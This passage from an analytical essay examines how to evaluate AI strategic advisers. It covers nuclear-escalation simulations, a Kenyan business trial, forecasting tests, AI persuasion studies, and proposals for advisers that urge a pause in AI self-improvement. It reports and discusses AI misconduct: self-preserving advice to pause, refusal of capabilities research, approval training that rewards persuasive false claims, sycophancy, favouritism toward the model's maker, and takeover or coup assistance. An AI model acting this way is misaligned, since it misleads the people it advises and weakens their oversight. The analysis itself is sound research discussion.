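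Models also advised countries differently, choosing a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the right advice may differ. They had no correct answers or human experts' answers to compare with the models' answers.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language of the question can matter even more. Nine models advised a nuclear power on the last move of a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. In another test, Touchent kept the question in English but made the model reason in Japanese, which cut the rate from 93% to 37%.

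In this game, a strike guarantees victory at no risk. An evaluator that counted wins would therefore have marked the Japanese answers as mistakes, even though most people would consider them much better advice.

### What a simulated crisis can show

Simulations are good for finding faults in a model. If its advice changes when someone repeats or translates the question, that is a fault whatever the right answer is. Researchers can also discover, before any government relies on a model, that it behaves dangerously under a deadline.

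Crisis simulations can't show that an AI's advice would work in a real crisis, because the outcome depends on the designer's assumptions about how opponents react. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that when language models also act as referees, they determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. If the adviser and the referee both overestimate how well threats work, threats will succeed in the game. Matlin argues that war games should serve as stress tests, and that no war game involving language models should inform policy without a separate safety case that others can audit.

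Real conflicts avoid this problem, but clear answers are again scarce. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) questioned models about a war as it unfolded. Some questions had checkable answers, but the question of whether the conflict was becoming a global war did not. In the models' early answers, "global war" meant direct military intervention by great powers. In later answers, it also included disruption of energy supplies and aviation. Even knowing how the war ended wouldn't settle which assessment was right.

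This limits what self-improvement in a simulator could achieve. A system could play thousands of simulated crises a day and keep the changes that won more games, as coding agents keep changes that pass more tests. In Payne's game, it would probably learn to escalate at the right moment. Those gains might compound and still make its advice to a real government worse.

### An AI business adviser in Kenya

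Business offers a better test, because an experimenter can give advice to some firms and not others, then compare their profits. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment, which followed 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs for five months. A randomly chosen group got access to an adviser based on GPT-4.

The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which suggestions they followed.

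If an AI adviser improves itself and offers ten good ideas instead of five, a user who picks badly may still choose one that loses money. Advising well partly means knowing what a particular user can carry out, and a general improvement in the model might not add that skill.

GPT-4 is now an old model, so the trial isn't a guide to what current systems could do for these businesses. But it does give an idea of how many firms and how much time it takes to measure whether an adviser has improved. A trial of 640 firms, split evenly between two groups, has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.22 standard deviations, ignoring the extra precision from data on earlier profits. Detecting an improvement half that size between two versions of an adviser would take about 2,560 firms. At five months per trial, developers could run only two rounds a year.

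### Ranking new ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) describes a faster test. The researchers asked language models which of 30 technology projects still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, would raise the most. All the projects had launched after the models' training ended, and the researchers registered the predictions before the results came in. Each model read anonymous summaries and compared every pair of projects in both orders to produce a full ranking.

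The human competitors were 346 managers, who each compared a few pairs of projects, and three investors with business school training, who each ranked all 30. The researchers scored each ranking by how well it matched the actual one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

| Forecaster | Match with actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
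| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The lead is clear over the managers (p = 0.001) but less certain over the best investor (p = 0.063). Picking the top model out of about 20 after seeing the results also inflates its score somewhat. In a second test on 26 projects, the scores were lower, though many of the same models did well again. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave 0.67, worse than Gemini alone.

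The managers did much better by another measure. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor. Several models captured a share similar to the managers'. An investor who can back only a few ventures cares mostly about finding the big successes, so the managers' ranking would have been more useful than one would expect from its score of 0.19.

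For a small investor choosing between projects, a good forecast is almost the same as good advice, because one investor's choice barely affects how much a project raises. A ministry's grain policy changes the harvest and the market, so a good forecast provides less of the advice the ministry needs. Kickstarter fundraising results also measure how much money a project attracts, not whether the product is good.

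Csaszar and colleagues suggest building simulated markets in which AI systems could practise strategy, much as robots practise in simulated physics before they enter the real world. The systems would then not have to wait for feedback. But robots can learn this way because engineers know the laws of motion, and nobody understands competitors and customers nearly as well.

### Does strategic skill rise with general ability?

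Nobody seems to have given several generations of models the same strategic problems under the same conditions. The nearest substitute is Csaszar and colleagues' comparison of 19 models released around the same time. They checked whether models that did well on three standard benchmarks also ranked the Kickstarter projects well.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rise in ranking score per standard deviation | Variation explained |
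|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level reasoning | 0.084 | 32% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0.045 | 9% |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 0.029 | 4% |

Only the result for Humanity's Last Exam was statistically significant. If it holds, a model that scores one standard deviation above average on that exam would have a ranking score of about 0.60 instead of the average 0.51, which means getting roughly three more pairs right out of every hundred. That gain would be useful, but it is small compared with the progress in coding, where the speedup Anthropic's models achieved on training code rose from 3 times to 52 times in under a year.

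The researchers conclude that foresight depends more on deep reasoning than on programming skill. The data support the link with reasoning better than the contrast with programming, because the difference between the two effects, 0.039, is about as large as the statistical uncertainty in either one. There were also exceptions, as the smallest Gemma model beat the largest and the Claude models came near the bottom despite strong results on most benchmarks.

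In crisis simulations, it isn't clear what improvement would look like. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which all five models tended to escalate, and a 2025 study of 12 newer models that still took catastrophic actions. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk. Payne noticed that his models had much the same strategic styles as an earlier generation had shown in simpler games. In Touchent's evenly balanced scenario, the smallest of three Claude models recommended a strike in 33% of English runs, while the two larger models did so in 0% and 93%.

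The evidence suggests that general progress in AI helps with strategic tasks that resemble forecasting. Researchers don't know whether it improves judgement in a crisis, because they can measure a model's aggression but can't determine what level is right.

### Why persuasiveness is a poor evaluator

Asking users whether advice convinced them rewards persuasiveness rather than good advice. It is still the obvious alternative when outcomes take too long to observe, because it is quick and easy and works for any question.

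Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured that skill in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it in a text chat with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The shifts in agreement below are relative to a chat about an unrelated topic.

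| Persuader | Shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | 13.9 points |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that an earlier study similarly found that factual detail mattered more than model size or tailoring the message to the listener.

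Claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This comparison alone is weak evidence because the two counts tend to rise together. There is stronger evidence in how poorly people detected falsehoods. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with a listener's sense that the other side had made things up, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

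Knowledge gave listeners limited protection against AI persuasion. The AI systems led human persuaders by 7.0 points among less informed listeners and by 5.4 points among better informed ones.

### How an adviser could become more convincing but no more correct

Suppose the ministry can't wait for harvests, so the developers of its grain adviser train each new version on the officials' preferences. For every question, the adviser writes one report with the right recommendation and another with the wrong recommendation. The right report contains more claims in half the pairs and fewer in the other half. The officials pick the right report 82% of the time when it has more claims and 22% when it has fewer.

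Overall, they choose the report with more claims 80% of the time and the right one 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Training on these choices could then go as follows:

1. The next version packs more claims into its reports, because that is what the officials' choices have in common. Its recommendations hardly improve.
2. The adviser runs out of strong, relevant facts. It adds weak or false ones, which win approval just as well because the officials seldom notice.
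3. Approval rises with every version, so the developers believe that the adviser is improving. If each rise is larger than the last, the gains even appear to compound.
4. After a year of reading these reports, the officials judge new versions partly by what earlier versions taught them. Their approval becomes an even less independent check.

Nobody in this example intends to deceive anyone. The problem is the same as when a coding agent exploits a flaw in its tests, except that here the flaw is in the judgement of the people who would have to notice it.

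More persuasive systems don't have to be less accurate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the most persuasive models and prompts in a 2025 study made less accurate claims. But the newer chatbot tested in the 2026 paper made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7% of its claims passed an accuracy threshold. Developers could therefore add fact-checking to the score and prevent much of the damage in the second step.

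Fact-checking wouldn't fix the first step, because a report can reach the wrong conclusion using only true statements. The adviser could list thirty real crop failures in support of a huge reserve and leave out how much stored grain rots. Developers could test how much approval depends on the recommendation itself by having the adviser argue for a larger reserve to one group of officials and against it to another. If both reports won similar approval, the officials' approval would not indicate which policy was right.

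Waiting before asking for approval would help only a little. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. By then, officials might have a more independent opinion, but they would already have bought the grain, and people can forget an argument whether or not it was sound.

Rewarding the adviser when users follow its advice would be no safer. In the Kenyan trial, the struggling entrepreneurs lost money because of the suggestions they chose to follow. A system trained on their choices would have learned to make more suggestions like those.

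## Proposals for AI advisers on global strategy, and when they would advise

Some writers hope that AI advisers could help people decide whether AI systems should go on improving themselves. A good enough adviser, itself produced by self-improvement, might conclude that the next round is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause.

### Dai's proposal

In a February 2026 post, *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai suggests making AI systems better at strategy. A strategically competent system might realize that AI systems are not yet good enough at alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to), philosophy or strategy for recursive self-improvement to be safe. It could then convince people to pause, or help those who already wanted to.

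Strategic competence is skill at choosing good high-level courses of action when feedback is slow, sparse or absent. Dai had earlier hoped to improve philosophical competence instead, so that aligned systems could help align the next generation and guide people through the transition to advanced AI. He now thinks that may be too hard. Both skills get little feedback from reality and depend on human judges, but Dai thinks people have a clearer idea of good strategy than of good philosophy. Developers can also start with easier strategic tasks. An adviser could learn to plan grain purchases for a month, then for a year, before advising on a ten-year reserve. This helps only if skill at short plans transfers to long ones.

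The proposal assumes that AI systems near human level are aligned. Dai warns that the effort could backfire if they aren't, because being better at strategy would help them take over. The proposal therefore suits people who are fairly confident that near-human systems will be aligned but worry about later ones.

Dai contrasts his plan with one in which AI systems refuse to do capabilities research. David Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, argues that a model that speeds up AI research helps build its own replacement, in a race that nobody is steering safely. Dai sees two problems with refusal. Models, like the many people who keep working on AI capabilities, may not be competent enough to decide to refuse. A company would also treat refusal as a fault and could probably train it away, which Manheim concedes too.

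Dai therefore prefers systems that use argument and advice to help people bring about a global pause. This fits an adviser's role better, since people still make the decision. But a company that can train a system not to refuse can also train it not to recommend a pause, so the plan depends on the advice reaching people outside the company.

### Goldhaber's argument

Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, makes a related argument with three premises:

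- people turn to AI advisers that they trust;
- the trust is deserved, because the advisers have good epistemics, meaning that they consistently use reliable methods to work out what is true;
- the advisers have shared epistemics, meaning a common foundation that lets different advisers and people trust one another's reasoning.

He argues that if all three hold, the advisers would warn against an intelligence explosion if and only if it was dangerous, and humanity could coordinate around the warning.

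The third premise does not follow from the second, because two governments could each have an excellent adviser and still not know whether the other's adviser was any good. Goldhaber notes that perfectly rational agents might agree anyway, but real advisers won't be perfectly rational.

He sketches two ways the coordination could happen. In one, everyone has a trusted adviser and knows that everyone else does too. People who privately oppose a race to superintelligence discover that a large majority agrees with them, and the race loses its support. In the other, governments learn from their advisers what their rivals are likely to do and which agreements would be stable, much as nuclear powers had to understand mutual deterrence during the Cold War.

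Goldhaber doesn't claim that wise advisers would necessarily favour a halt. He strongly opposes building them to promote one, because nobody would have a reason to trust an answer that developers chose in advance.

Both proposals work only if four conditions hold: the system can give such advice, it would give it candidly, people ask for it and permit it, and somebody then acts on it. Even if each condition had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of all four holding would be only about 24%.

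### Is the system able to give such advice?

Current models can already estimate the risk from AI. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% of estimates fell between 0% and 70%.

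The models' agreement may come mostly from drawing on the same sources rather than from reasoning in similar ways. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. If 241 models repeat the same published polls, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the polls themselves. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% to 13% across the price range, which could reflect better reasoning or differences in training.

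An adviser has to compare the risk under different policies, not just estimate the current risk. Suppose the risk is 10% if developers carry on, and a pause that everyone observed would cut it to 6%. If only the careful developers paused, the careless ones would take the lead and the risk would rise to 15%. If these two outcomes are equally likely, the average risk after calling for a pause is 10.5%, slightly worse than carrying on. Such comparisons require answers to conditional questions, on which AI forecasters have done worse than on ordinary ones.

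The AI researcher Carl Shulman opposes early voluntary pauses for a similar reason. In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, he argues that if the most worried companies stopped, the least worried would gain influence. He thinks a pause would achieve much more once AI is automating AI research, when developers without a pause might have two months rather than two years to make a system safe. He also sees a stronger case for binding international controls at that stage. So a competent adviser might recommend preparing for a pause now and starting it later.

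One comment on Dai's post suggests that an AI adviser wouldn't need much strategic competence to recommend a slowdown, only better general reasoning. In another, Goldhaber expects strategic competence to improve largely along with general capability, but thinks shared and trusted epistemics would need deliberate work. The comments are plausible about recognizing the danger but less convincing about choosing the policy, because tests of strategic advice haven't shown that general progress improves judgement in a crisis.

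### Tools for strategic awareness

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) breaks strategic advice into smaller services, which makes it easier to see which parts developers could improve. It describes three tools:

- "Ambient superforecasting" turns an everyday question into several precise ones, estimates their probabilities and explains the results.
- "Scenario planning on tap" simulates a situation hundreds of times, with AI systems playing the main actors and a game master deciding what follows from their choices. It then reports the common outcomes and the points where small changes mattered.
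- "Automated OSINT", short for open-source intelligence, uses public information to suggest why a government or company might have acted as it did.

A government considering a pause could use all three. It could forecast how soon AI will automate research, explore how rivals might respond to a treaty, and look for signs that a rival is secretly building data centres.

Forethought expects forecasting to have the clearest path to improvement, because developers can score forecasts. Scenario planning is harder to improve because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then, and a biased game master would distort the results. Public information may also be least complete where it matters most, on secret projects. Self-improvement would therefore probably make the forecasting tool better much sooner than the scenario-planning tool or the one that relies on public information, and a pause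 would depend heavily on the latter two.

Goldhaber assumes that advisers will produce good answers but worries that people won't be able to validate them. Advice to pause would be especially hard to validate, because if governments paused and no disaster followed, they still wouldn't know whether one would have happened without the pause.

### Would the advice be candid?

The companies that build advisers would lose money if AI development paused. In a later post, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber warns that these companies have an incentive to train away any concerns their systems express about AI development.

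Some evidence suggests that models favour their makers. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own company than to the others. The paper found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. In one of the most extreme answers, a DeepSeek model said DeepSeek should not face more regulation over an allegation that the company had improperly harvested OpenAI's data.

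The study can't show whether anyone intended this. The effect was also modest. The largest, for xAI, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean complete favouritism. But users would struggle to notice such a bias in a single conversation, and it could matter when the arguments for and against a pause are closely balanced. On the other hand, the models in Kauk's test readily gave AI a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. Developers evidently haven't trained the models not to give this answer, though it does them little harm while nobody acts on it.

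An AI system might also have a stake in whether development pauses, because a pause would protect it from replacement. If it acted to preserve itself, as Manheim thinks current systems tend to, its advice to pause could be as self-interested as a company's advice to continue.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could distort advice even if the developer were neutral. Goldhaber compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves the patient's health, not just the patient's wishes, and also has duties to the public. Training on approval rewards pleasing the user instead, as in the example of the flattered grain officials.

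Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes a way to reduce an AI adviser's incentive to manipulate. Suppose a plan would save a ministry $100 million, and the ministry has a 30% chance of adopting it after an honest report and a 90% chance after an exaggerated one. If developers reward the adviser for money actually saved, it is credited with an average of $30 million for reporting honestly and $90 million for exaggerating. If they reward it for what the plan would save once adopted, it is credited with $100 million either way, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

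That second reward is hard to measure because developers see results only for plans that the ministry adopts. If they score the adviser on those results, it can raise its score by winning acceptance mainly in years when any plan would work. They have no results at all for a global pause. Drexler's method removes a motive to mislead, but developers would still need a good evaluator. He also warns that if developers compete for users, the most popular advisers may be the most seductive.

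### Could an AI improve itself safely?

Dai's adviser would recommend a pause for people's sake. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2023), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that even a misaligned AI would often have its own reason to stop improving itself, because its improved successor might not share its goals. In his example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value that instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI would consider it a dangerous failure.

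Salib's prediction depends on the order in which an AI becomes able to improve itself, recognize the risk, and align its successors:

| Order | What happens |
|---|---|
| Recognizes the risk first | Pauses until it can both improve itself and align the result |
| Improves itself, then recognizes the risk, then learns alignment | Improves for a while, then pauses until it solves alignment |
| Any other order | Improves without a pause |

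He thinks recognizing the risk is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, so the pause would come at the start. Something similar happened in a tabletop exercise, according to a comment on Manheim's post: the misaligned AIs refused to start an intelligence explosion because they didn't expect to control the result.

AI development hasn't followed this pattern so far. Models can describe the risk, and they also write most of the code at Anthropic, where people use them to build their successors. This shows that a model can describe a danger without changing its behaviour, but it doesn't refute Salib's argument, which concerns systems that pursue their own goals and decide whether to improve.

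Another objection is that an AI might find a safe way to improve itself. A commenter on Manheim's post argues that the methods that produced an AI already work well for systems like it, so it could build on its own structure in careful steps. It would improve more slowly than a reckless rival, but a lead of a few months might be enough to keep it ahead. In reply to similar suggestions, Salib argues that even running faster could change a system's goals, and that exact copies could become competitors if each valued only its own output.

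The objection is strong because what is safe for the AI may not be safe for people. A misaligned system that could reliably preserve its own goals would have no reason to stop and good reason not to warn anyone. Salib's argument therefore gives little support for relying on a misaligned adviser, and Dai's proposal still depends on its assumption about alignment.

### Who asks, and who hears the answer?

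Political leaders already consult chatbots. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he used ChatGPT for a second opinion, as Tavares (2025) reports in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his side of a dispute over who should attend cabinet meetings. An opposition politician accused Lee of framing the question to get a favourable response, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026). Lee's office said he had only checked legal facts.

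A leader could do the same with AI policy. "How do we win the race?" and "Should we be racing?" lead to different advice, and an adviser that answers only the question it is asked may never mention a pause. Limiting an adviser's sources could have the same effect. The chatbot on America.gov, which the US government launched in September 2026, uses only official government sources, according to Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*. That suits questions about passports, but such a system would be poorly equipped to tell a government that its policy was wrong.

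Drexler expects leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves. The need for speed may favour handing tactical decisions to AI systems, such as when to fire a defensive missile, but strategy usually allows time to think. He argues that an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options, with the drawbacks and risks of each. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* takes nearly the opposite view, that refusing to defer to AI systems on more and more decisions becomes uncompetitive as the systems become more capable.

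They may both be right about different periods. Drexler's argument works when leaders have time to compare the options and can understand them. If AI research sped up so much that a country would lose its lead by delaying a month, a leader might approve whatever the adviser listed first. The adviser would then in effect be making the decision, even though the leader still held the authority.

Who else gets the advice matters just as much. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a few officials or executives could gain exclusive access to AI systems that plan better than any human expert. A head of state could use these systems' advice to work out how to put loyal AI systems into the military and which ones would support a coup. Forethought recommends making rules against such assistance and giving several independent parties access to the same capabilities.

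Exclusive access would also make the advice useless as a basis for agreement. A leader with the only strong adviser would benefit if everyone else paused, so rivals would have good reason to distrust any recommendation that they pause.

Wider access reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Forethought's *Design sketches* favours distributing strategic tools broadly, though it accepts that they could also help schemers. If the tools work better with more computing power, the richest users will still get the best advice. Organizations may also be slow to adopt the tools, because someone inside has to stake their reputation on them.

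Some governments may prefer a distorted adviser. Shulman imagines a regime that selects AI systems for how well they strengthen loyalty to the ruling party. Its officials then use the same systems, and the leadership ends up believing its own propaganda. Even with plenty of AI advice, such a regime would have no shared basis with anyone else for judging what is true.

### Would anyone act on it?

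A commenter on Dai's post objects that many strategically competent people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but can't get the world to coordinate. Events in September 2026 fit this objection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging slower AI development, and about a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking governments to regulate it. But at the launch of America.gov, President Trump said, "We do not surrender to fears about what technologies will do to us", Engadget reports.

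The same commenter thinks AI systems would differ mainly in having much more influence over the world, and expects that in most futures where they refuse to improve themselves, they succeed only because they have taken over. People would not have chosen that kind of pause by following advice.

A commenter on Manheim's post replies more hopefully that people race partly because they are unsure how real the danger is. If the danger is real, more capable AI systems will become more certain of it, and they could educate people and work towards a treaty. Another commenter doubts this, because AI systems could face the same pressures as people. Each might reason that if it held back, a rival company's system would go ahead anyway, and companies would favour systems that believed whatever kept research moving.

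Whether shared advice could stop a race depends on what each side expects to gain. Suppose two governments choose independently, and the numbers show how good each result is for the one choosing:

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 7 | 5 |

This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too. Here a government should pause if it thinks the other is more than 62.5% likely to pause. Trusted advisers could help a great deal by convincing each side that the other has reached the same conclusion.

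If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 7, racing would be better whatever the other side did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and knowing that the other government had received the same advice wouldn't help. The two sides would need to change the payoffs. If inspections and penalties cut the value of racing alone from 12 to 9, pausing would again make sense, but only for a government at least 83% sure that the other would pause.

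Goldhaber fears that conflicting advisers would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, conflicting advice could do so by convincing one government that it could win the race safely. Even if the game remained a stag hunt, conflicting advice could prevent cooperation by making each side less sure that the other would cooperate. Shared advice is therefore most useful when the danger is so clear that nobody wants to win alone. Otherwise, advisers would have to help design the inspections, which Goldhaber also hopes they will do.

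Shulman adds that leaders might listen because ignoring a publicly available adviser with an excellent record could look more like falsifying accounts than making an honest mistake. At present, nobody can easily prove that a politician ignored good advice. He imagines officials in Wuhan in 2019 whose advisers tell them to report unexplained illnesses, and who know that ignoring the warning would end their careers. Politicians could also cite the adviser to deflect blame for unpopular decisions.

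The argument that AI advisers could earn trust through a track record is one of the most convincing parts of the case for them, but it applies better to pandemics than to a pause. A vaccine programme produces visible results within months, so an adviser can build a record. For a pause, leaders would have to trust an adviser because it had been right about other things, and assume that its skill carries over to a question that may never be settled.

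The company that built the adviser might ignore or suppress its advice. A commenter on Manheim's post finds it hard to imagine a laboratory obeying an automated researcher that says it must pause. The best arguments might be hard for people to follow, managers would badly want to continue, and staff would come under pressure to retrain the system to stop objecting. A laboratory would find it harder to suppress advice from an outside body using a system the laboratory didn't control.

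### An adviser that stops its own gains

An adviser could coherently recommend stopping the recursive self-improvement that was making it better. It might recognize that nobody can align its successor, even though it can't do so either, just as an engineer can see that a bridge is unsafe without knowing how to build a safe one. But if people followed that advice, the process would stop soon after advisers became good enough to give it, which limits how far recursive self-improvement can raise the quality of advice.

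The warning could easily come too late. In the earlier example of a rising growth rate, if the adviser first recognized the danger after the eighth round and governments took two more rounds to agree on a pause, they would be pausing systems more than twice as capable as those the adviser had warned about. A late warning is more likely if advice improves more slowly than research ability. Dai's plan is in effect an attempt to get the warning earlier, by improving strategic competence before research ability reaches a dangerous level.

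A self-improvement loop wouldn't make that choice by itself. If its evaluator rewards research progress, a version that recommends stopping scores badly and the loop discards it. People would have to protect that version, or judge it by something other than how much research it helped them do. Drexler's model makes this easier, because the adviser is one service among many and doesn't run the research that improves it. A company could keep a trusted adviser unchanged while other systems continued to develop, and ask it whether their development should continue.

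A pause could also make advice more useful without making the adviser more capable. If a laboratory releases a new AI adviser on grain every four months, officials get three versions between one harvest and the next and never learn much about any of them. During a three-year pause, they could compare one version's recommendations with three harvests and learn how far to trust it.

It is less clear whether the adviser itself could keep improving. A commenter on Goldhaber's later post asks whether developers can achieve good epistemics in fields with little data, such as philosophy and long-range strategy, without greatly increasing AI capabilities in general. If so, a treaty could ban research on more powerful models while allowing work on better advisers. Otherwise, a method that let an adviser learn strategy from a few dozen cases would be the sort of breakthrough the treaty was meant to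 prevent.

The adviser would help least with deciding when to end the pause. Dai's adviser recommends stopping because AI systems aren't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy, and it would still have those weaknesses during the pause. Salib's cautious AI has the same problem, since it must solve alignment without first becoming more capable. Redwood Research suggests deferring to AI systems that are only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research and strategy. An adviser at that level might make progress during the pause, but one that stopped just below it would leave most of the work to people.
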